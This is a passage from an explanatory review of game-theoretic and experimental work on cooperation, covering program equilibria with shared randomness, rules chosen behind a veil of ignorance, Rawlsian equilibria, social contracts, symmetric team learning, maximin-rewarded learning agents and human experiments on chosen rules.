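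All these programs bind the players only if the computer runs the code that the players showed each other. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the program it uses to divide its donations. If the charity could secretly replace the program afterwards, publishing it would bind the charity no more than a promise would.

### What shared randomness adds

With three players, Oesterheld's method may never finish if ε is below 1/2. Each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is then more than one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines which round of an imaginary repeated game they are in, and each program simulates the others only in earlier rounds. Programs that store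 and reuse the results can finish in a reasonable time.

The programs can also use shared random numbers to toss a coin. With T = 8, they can agree that the row player exploits the column player if the next number is below one half, and that the roles reverse otherwise. Each player's expected payoff is then 4. A player might submit a program that defects whenever it loses the toss, but the other program would probably detect this in an earlier simulated round and defect too. The first program would then earn close to 1 if ε is small. This threat makes a single lottery enforceable, even though the loser would prefer to ignore the result.

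Separate coins can't achieve this. If both players cooperate independently with probability x, each expects

3x² + 8x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 6x − 4x².

The highest possible value is 3.25, at x = 3/4. The players sometimes both defect, and they often both cooperate when one exploiting the other would have produced more points in total.

In the ordinary running game, a shared coin does not let the players reach any new average payoffs. Each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own move and one that depends on the other's, so average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games with payoffs of this form, simulation-based programs without shared random numbers can reach any payoffs that independent strategies produce, provided each player gets more than its security level.

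Other games may need shared randomness even to sustain plain cooperation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless the other two both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three times in four. Without shared random numbers, each of the other programs can hire a lawyer at most three times in four, independently of the other, so both hire one at most 9 times in 16. The defector then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 it would get from full cooperation. Defecting in return doesn't stop the defector from gaining either. Cooper and colleagues show that no simulation-based programs of the kind they study can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, but their programs can with it.

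### Who stands behind the veil?

A rule that is fair to the people who choose it can still harm everyone else. If the players are two sellers and cooperating means charging a high price, both would choose a rule that requires it from behind a veil that covers only themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares Rawls's veil with other impartial points of view for judging moral rules, such as Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Sellers who are impartial only between themselves don't meet that standard, because they leave out the buyers.

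Suppose the sellers have eight customers, each of whom gains 1 point by buying at the low price. At the high price, all eight still buy, but each gains only half a point.

| | Each seller | Each customer | Average of all ten | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High price | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being any of the ten people, would find the two prices equally good on average, because the sellers gain exactly what the customers lose. Maximin favours the low price. If the high price makes one customer stop buying, that customer loses the remaining 0.5 and the sellers lose 0.75 in profit. The average then falls to 0.875, so the observer also prefers the low price.

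The rule chosen behind the veil can still favour the sellers when the customers are included. If the sellers were poor farmers and each customer had 10 points at the low price, maximin would select the high price, because it raises the lowest payoff from 1 to 3. The average would again be the same at both prices as long as everyone kept buying.

The methods that enforce cooperation work equally well for agreements that harm outsiders. Repeated play can sustain a cartel as easily as other cooperation, and pricing programs able to read each other's code could keep prices high even if the sellers met only once.

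## Proposals and experiments with rules chosen behind the veil

Players who don't yet know their roles have a reason to prefer a fair rule. They still have to work out which rule is fair, and follow it once they learn their roles. Computer scientists have turned parts of this idea into definitions, theorems and learning agents, while psychologists and economists have tested other parts on people.

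### A lottery for the worst-off player

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (Istrate, 2021) defines a Rawlsian equilibrium as a lottery over Pareto-efficient outcomes that maximizes the worst-off player's expected payoff. If several lotteries do this equally well, one qualifies only if none of the others would raise one player's expected payoff without lowering the other's.

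In the running game, mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are all efficient. Suppose a lottery selects mutual cooperation with probability a, and one of the unequal outcomes otherwise. The players' expected payoffs then average 3a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + a. The worse-off player can't get more than the average, which is highest at a = 1, so the only Rawlsian equilibrium is certain mutual cooperation.

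If T rises to 8, the average becomes 4 − a, and the Rawlsian equilibrium is a fair coin toss over who exploits whom. Although the equilibrium is named after Rawls, Istrate's definition gives the same result as Harsanyi's approach in this case because it applies maximin to expected payoffs, not final ones.

The definition is more useful when players want to coordinate but disagree about how. A longer version of the paper, *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020), gives payoffs for two people who would rather meet than not but prefer different places, B and S:

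| | Column goes to B | Column goes to S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to B** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to S** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

Only the two outcomes in which they meet are efficient. If a lottery sends both to B with probability x, the row player expects 3 − x and the column player 2 + x. The smaller expected payoff is largest at x = 1/2, where each player expects 2.5. Always meeting at the same place would leave one of them with 2. If each tossed a separate coin, they would miss each other half the time and average 1.5.

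The two players can produce a shared coin toss without a third party. Each tosses a coin and tells the other the result, and they go to B if the results match and to S if they differ. Only one of the coins has to be fair for both places to be equally likely, as long as neither player can choose what to report after hearing the other's result.

Once the coin tosses have determined a meeting place, neither player gains by going to the other one, so the rule needs no enforcer. If both are due to meet at B, for example, the row player would get 1 instead of 2 by going to S. But in the running game, a player told to cooperate gains a point by disobeying. A Rawlsian equilibrium is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium, so players may have no reason to stick to the outcome it identifies.

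Istrate's other examples show how much the result depends on comparing payoffs between people. Suppose meeting at B pays the row player 6 and the column player 1, while meeting at S pays them 3 and 2. The Rawlsian equilibrium is to meet at S, so the row player gives up 3 points for the column player to gain 1. Another version of the definition uses only each player's own ranking of the efficient outcomes. If there are two such outcomes and the players rank them in opposite order, it selects a fair coin toss between them, whatever the size of the payoffs. This avoids the need for a common scale, which was a weak point in Harsanyi's argument, but it treats small and huge sacrifices alike.

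Istrate shows that a computer can find a Rawlsian equilibrium by solving a series of linear programs, a type of problem for which fast methods exist. A superrational player looking for the best randomized strategy for everyone to share faces a much harder problem, for which no known method is fast in general.

Istrate also considers agents that abandon the cooperative move only if doing so multiplies their payoff by more than some factor. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 3, a ratio of 4/3, so an agent with a factor of 1.4 would keep cooperating. But subtracting 1 from every payoff raises the ratio to 3/2, and the same agent would then defect, although the incentives are the same.

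### Contracts that everyone would accept

Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, take players who already know their roles and ask what binding rules they would accept. Their social contract changes a game's payoffs through rewards and fines. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- Selfish players in the new game reach a result as good as the best one in the original game, according to a chosen moral aim.
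- No outcome pays more points in total than it did before.
- Every player expects at least as much from the new game as from the old one.

Their method starts from what the players would get without a contract, which is 1 each in the running game. Mutual cooperation produces 6 points in total, 4 more than mutual defection. The contract splits this surplus equally, so each player gets 1 + 2 = 3. It then divides the total from every other outcome in the same proportions. If only one player defects, each gets 2, instead of 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Mutual defection still pays 1 each. These payoffs match those under the earlier contract in which a defector pays the other player 2 points, so cooperating earns a player one point more than defecting, whatever the other player does.

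Because the players know their roles, the contract preserves any advantage one of them starts with. Suppose mutual defection paid the row player 2 and the column player 1. The surplus would then be 3, and the contract would give them 3.5 and 2.5, even though mutual cooperation paid 3 each before the contract. Behind a veil, neither player would know who had the better fallback, so neither could use it to demand a larger share.

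Davoust and Rovatsos prove that a suitable contract exists for any game if the moral aim is to maximize the total payoff. However, their construction doesn't always work as they describe. Suppose T = 8 and the contract tells the row player to defect and the column player to cooperate, for 4 points each. Reversing the roles pays each player slightly less than 4, and mutual cooperation pays 3 each. If the row player cooperates by mistake, the column player does better to defect, so following the plan is not a dominant strategy, contrary to their proof. A large fine for departing from the plan would fix this, and the second condition allows such a fine because it lets a contract destroy points but not create them.

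For other moral aims, including maximin, they prove that some games have no suitable contract. Suppose one player can keep 5 points, leaving the other with 0, or share so that both get 2. Maximin favours sharing. But the first player would only accept a contract that gave them at least 5 points, and no outcome produces more than 5 in total, so the other player would get nothing. Two players who followed maximin would both have agreed to share if they had decided before knowing which of them would make the choice.

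A contract can usually make some progress toward the moral aim if there is a surplus to distribute. If sharing gave the players 2 and 4 instead, the total would rise from 5 to 6, and a contract could give the extra point to the worse-off player. That player would get 1, which is still less than the minimum of 2 under sharing. Davoust and Rovatsos show that the improvement can be an arbitrarily small fraction of what the moral aim requires.

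The theorem also assumes that payoffs are transferable, like money, and that everyone correctly predicts how the original game would go. If each player in the running example expected to exploit the other and get 4, they would demand 8 points between them, but no outcome gives them more than 6 in total. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that software agents could avoid such disagreements by showing each other their programs.

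Who writes the contract also matters. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that when every player can offer binding payments, players may use them strategically to influence one another, and the efficient payments may not be best replies. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies contracts that players sign before a prisoner's dilemma and that transfer nothing between them. One condition for two players is that exploitation does not produce a larger total than mutual cooperation. The running game meets this condition because exploitation produces a total of 4 points and mutual cooperation produces 6, but a game with T = 8 does not meet it. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) extends contracts to learning agents, which can voluntarily accept binding transfers of reward.

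### Plans made before roles are known

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) apply the veil of ignorance to programming a team. Suppose a company writes the software for its delivery robots before it knows where each robot will start or what type it will be. A plan has to tell a robot what to do in every situation. If every robot is equally likely to end up in any given situation, choosing plans is a symmetric game, even though the robots will later have different roles.

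The paper's main theorem concerns symmetric games in which all players receive the same payoff. Suppose everyone uses the same plan, and no small change made by everyone together would improve the result. Then no single player can improve the result by changing its own plan, however large the change, so the shared plan is a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that one player could improve the result by switching to another action. Now suppose that each player in a team of two switches with a probability of 1 per cent. Exactly one of them switches about 2 per cent of the time, and both switch 0.01 per cent of the time. Switching together might be disastrous, but if the probability of switching is small enough, it happens too rarely to outweigh the gain from switching alone. The small joint change would then improve the result, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

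This argument fails in the running game because a player who alone switches to defection gains 1 point while the other loses 3. If both players cooperate with probability x, each expects 1 + 2x points, so the best shared plan is to cooperate always, even though either player would gain by abandoning it alone. When both become slightly more likely to defect, each is as likely to lose the 3 points as to gain the 1, so both do worse on average.

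The theorem tolerates small differences in payoffs. If each player's payoff is within ε of a common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the running game, the closest common payoff is the players' average, from which individual payoffs differ by up to 2 points. The theorem therefore guarantees only that no player can gain more than 4 points, which is true whatever the players do because no two payoffs differ by more than that. Giving both players the average would make the theorem apply, but then cooperating would be the better move anyway. Emmons and colleagues left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because they could not give it a common payoff without losing its essential structure.

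One of their examples shows how a plan made behind the veil works in a team. Two robots arrive at a resource that only one can use. Each privately knows whether its need is high, which makes the resource worth 6, or low, which makes it worth 4. High and low need are equally likely. If both robots are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, but if both are, they destroy it. The team's payoff is the resource's value to the robot that gets it.

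The best shared plan is for each robot to be cautious when its need is low and aggressive one time in six when its need is high. By the rules of the example, this is worth about 5.04, although the paper's appendix gives 4.28. Always being cautious is worth 5. If only the first robot is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the team gets 5.25, but this requires the robots to have different plans.

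If each robot cared only about getting the resource for its own owner, the shared plan would break down. An aggressive robot gets the resource whenever the other is cautious, and a robot facing an aggressive one gets nothing whatever it does. Two selfish robots could therefore both be aggressive and destroy the resource. The veil helps the designer find a good plan, but the robots follow it because they share a payoff.

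Even in a team, the theorem covers only one player changing at a time. Suppose two taxis must choose between passengers going home and those going to work, and the team gets 2 points if they split up and 1 if they don't. The best shared plan is for each to toss a coin, which averages 1.5. Neither taxi can raise that average alone. But if one favours one group even slightly, the second can raise the average by always taking the other group. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside certain special cases, players can always improve on a shared plan that involves randomizing if more than one of them changes. In games with random payoffs, the best shared plan they found involved randomizing 36 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the game.

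### Learners that care about the worst off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) builds maximin into the rewards of learning agents. Its agents, called RAWL·E, are deep Q-learners. Each gets an extra reward of 0.4 when its action raises the well-being of the worst-off agent, and a penalty of 0.4 when it could have done so but chose another action.

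Four agents live on a grid, gather berries and eat them to stay healthy. They can also throw berries to each other. In one environment, tall agents can harvest only berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being score depends on its health and the berries it is carrying.

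The comparison group was deep Q-learners without the maximin term. Both kinds of agent got a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. The researchers tested each group in 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the averages, with inequality on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1.

| | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E | Tall and short: baseline | Tall and short: RAWL·E |
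|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

RAWL·E agents shared more berries and were more equal. The worst-off agent had a clearly higher well-being score in both environments, but the differences in how many berries it ate and how many were eaten in total were not statistically significant. The groups survived for almost the same number of steps.

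The maximin term may not account for the whole difference. The researchers cut the RAWL·E agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 to avoid giving them more reward overall. The cut made throwing berries relatively more attractive even without the maximin term. A control group with the lower rewards but no maximin term would separate the two effects. The published health settings also look doubtful. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step can't starve within 50 steps, yet some episodes ended early because all the agents had died.

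RAWL·E changes agents' goals rather than having them choose a rule behind a veil. Each agent sees its own position and everyone's well-being before it acts. The agents develop what Woodgate and colleagues call norms, patterns of behaviour that 90 per cent of the group share, such as throwing a berry when healthy and well supplied while a neighbour is doing badly. But each agent learns these norms separately, without any agreement.

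Suppose each player in the running game uses a simplified version of the maximin term, adding the lower of the two payoffs to its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 4 + 0 = 4, so cooperating is the best reply to cooperation. But cooperating with a defector is worth 0, and mutual defection is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so defecting is still the best reply to defection. A player should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will.

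If each player instead added the other's payoff to its own, cooperating would be better by 2 points whatever the other did. Concern for the worst off makes cooperation possible but leaves mutual defection as a second equilibrium, whereas enough concern for the total removes the dilemma. The experiments with RAWL·E don't test this difference, because they include no agents rewarded for raising the total. They also don't mix RAWL·E agents with selfish ones, so they don't show whether RAWL·E agents would keep sharing when exploited.

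### What people choose behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people actually choose a rule. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, with an AI assistant to help. The other three members were bots, though participants in most of the studies were not told this. Some positions in the group offered much better harvests than others.

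Participants chose whether the assistant would follow a principle of helping the most disadvantaged members or one of collecting as many trees as possible by helping members who already had good positions. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off. If half of those who knew their position made this choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of those behind the veil did.

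| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written description of the task | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3. Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4. Participants told the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5. Principles labelled only A and B | 235 | not significant | |

The two large studies give the best estimates, and their effects are much smaller than the one in study 1. In study 5, the effect was no longer significant when the labels didn't mention disadvantage, even though participants could still see from a chart how each principle would affect the group. This suggests that the wording matters, but a sample of only 235 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

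Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. Among participants behind the veil in study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. Study 4 also complicates the argument, because people still favoured the worst off when they knew the others were bots, which can't benefit from fairness.

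Not all earlier experiments on the veil support maximin. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Frohlich and others in which people preferred a mixed principle, with a guaranteed minimum and as much as possible for the group above it. Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' own experiments could not choose such a mixture.

After the game, the researchers assigned participants to new positions at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They looked at people whose principle had helped them before but no longer would. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst off, 66 per cent of people who had chosen behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent, so the veil did not make that choice more stable.

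The gap between 66 and 30 per cent may have arisen because the two groups differed from the start in how much they cared about the principle, rather than because the veil made people more committed to their choice. Everyone in this comparison had been in a disadvantaged position. Those who knew this when they first chose had a selfish reason to help the worst off, which disappeared when their position improved. Those behind the veil didn't know their position, so fewer of them would have chosen for that reason.

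The studies show which rule people pick and whether they would pick it again, but not whether they would obey it. The assistant carried out the chosen rule automatically, so participants could not break it for their own benefit. Someone who endorses a rule in a questionnaire might still defect when obeying it means losing a point.

### Does choosing a rule change how people play?

Economists have tested whether people cooperate more under a rule because they chose it. People who vote for a cooperative rule may be more cooperative anyway, so researchers can't answer this simply by comparing groups that adopt a rule with groups that don't.

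In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) used a lottery to solve this problem. People played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners from a small group, then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected on a cooperator. A computer decided at random whether each group's vote would count. If it didn't, the computer also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The players then learned whether the fine applied and whether their vote had decided it.

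The experimenters could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether the group or the computer had introduced the fine. Cooperation was higher when the group had chosen the fine. So neither the fine itself nor the tendency of cooperative people to vote for it explains the whole increase.

The running game shows why the source of the rule could matter. A fine of 2 points for defecting on a cooperator lowers the payoff for doing so from 4 to 2. Cooperating, which pays 3, is then the best reply to cooperation, but defecting is still the best reply to defection. As with the simplified maximin term, a player should cooperate only if the other is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect. Learning that the group voted for the fine may make a player more confident that the other will cooperate, whereas a player learns nothing about the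 others from a computer's random decision. People may also feel more obliged to follow a rule that their group has chosen.

Everyone in the experiment faced the same payoffs and knew them when voting, so there was no veil of ignorance. The rule also changed those payoffs, so the players did not have to keep a promise they would always gain by breaking. The study adds evidence that how a group adopts a rule can affect whether its members cooperate under it. The learners in most of the experiments on Q-learning and gradients could not show such an effect, because they respond only to moves and payoffs and have no record of who chose the rules.

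In a later paper, *The Democracy Effect* (2019), Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei reanalysed the data with a simpler method and again found that people cooperated more under a rule they had chosen. They found no such effect in a new experiment where people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. This fits the idea that a vote helps by changing what people expect of each other, since those expectations didn't affect pay in the new experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle whether this explanation is right.
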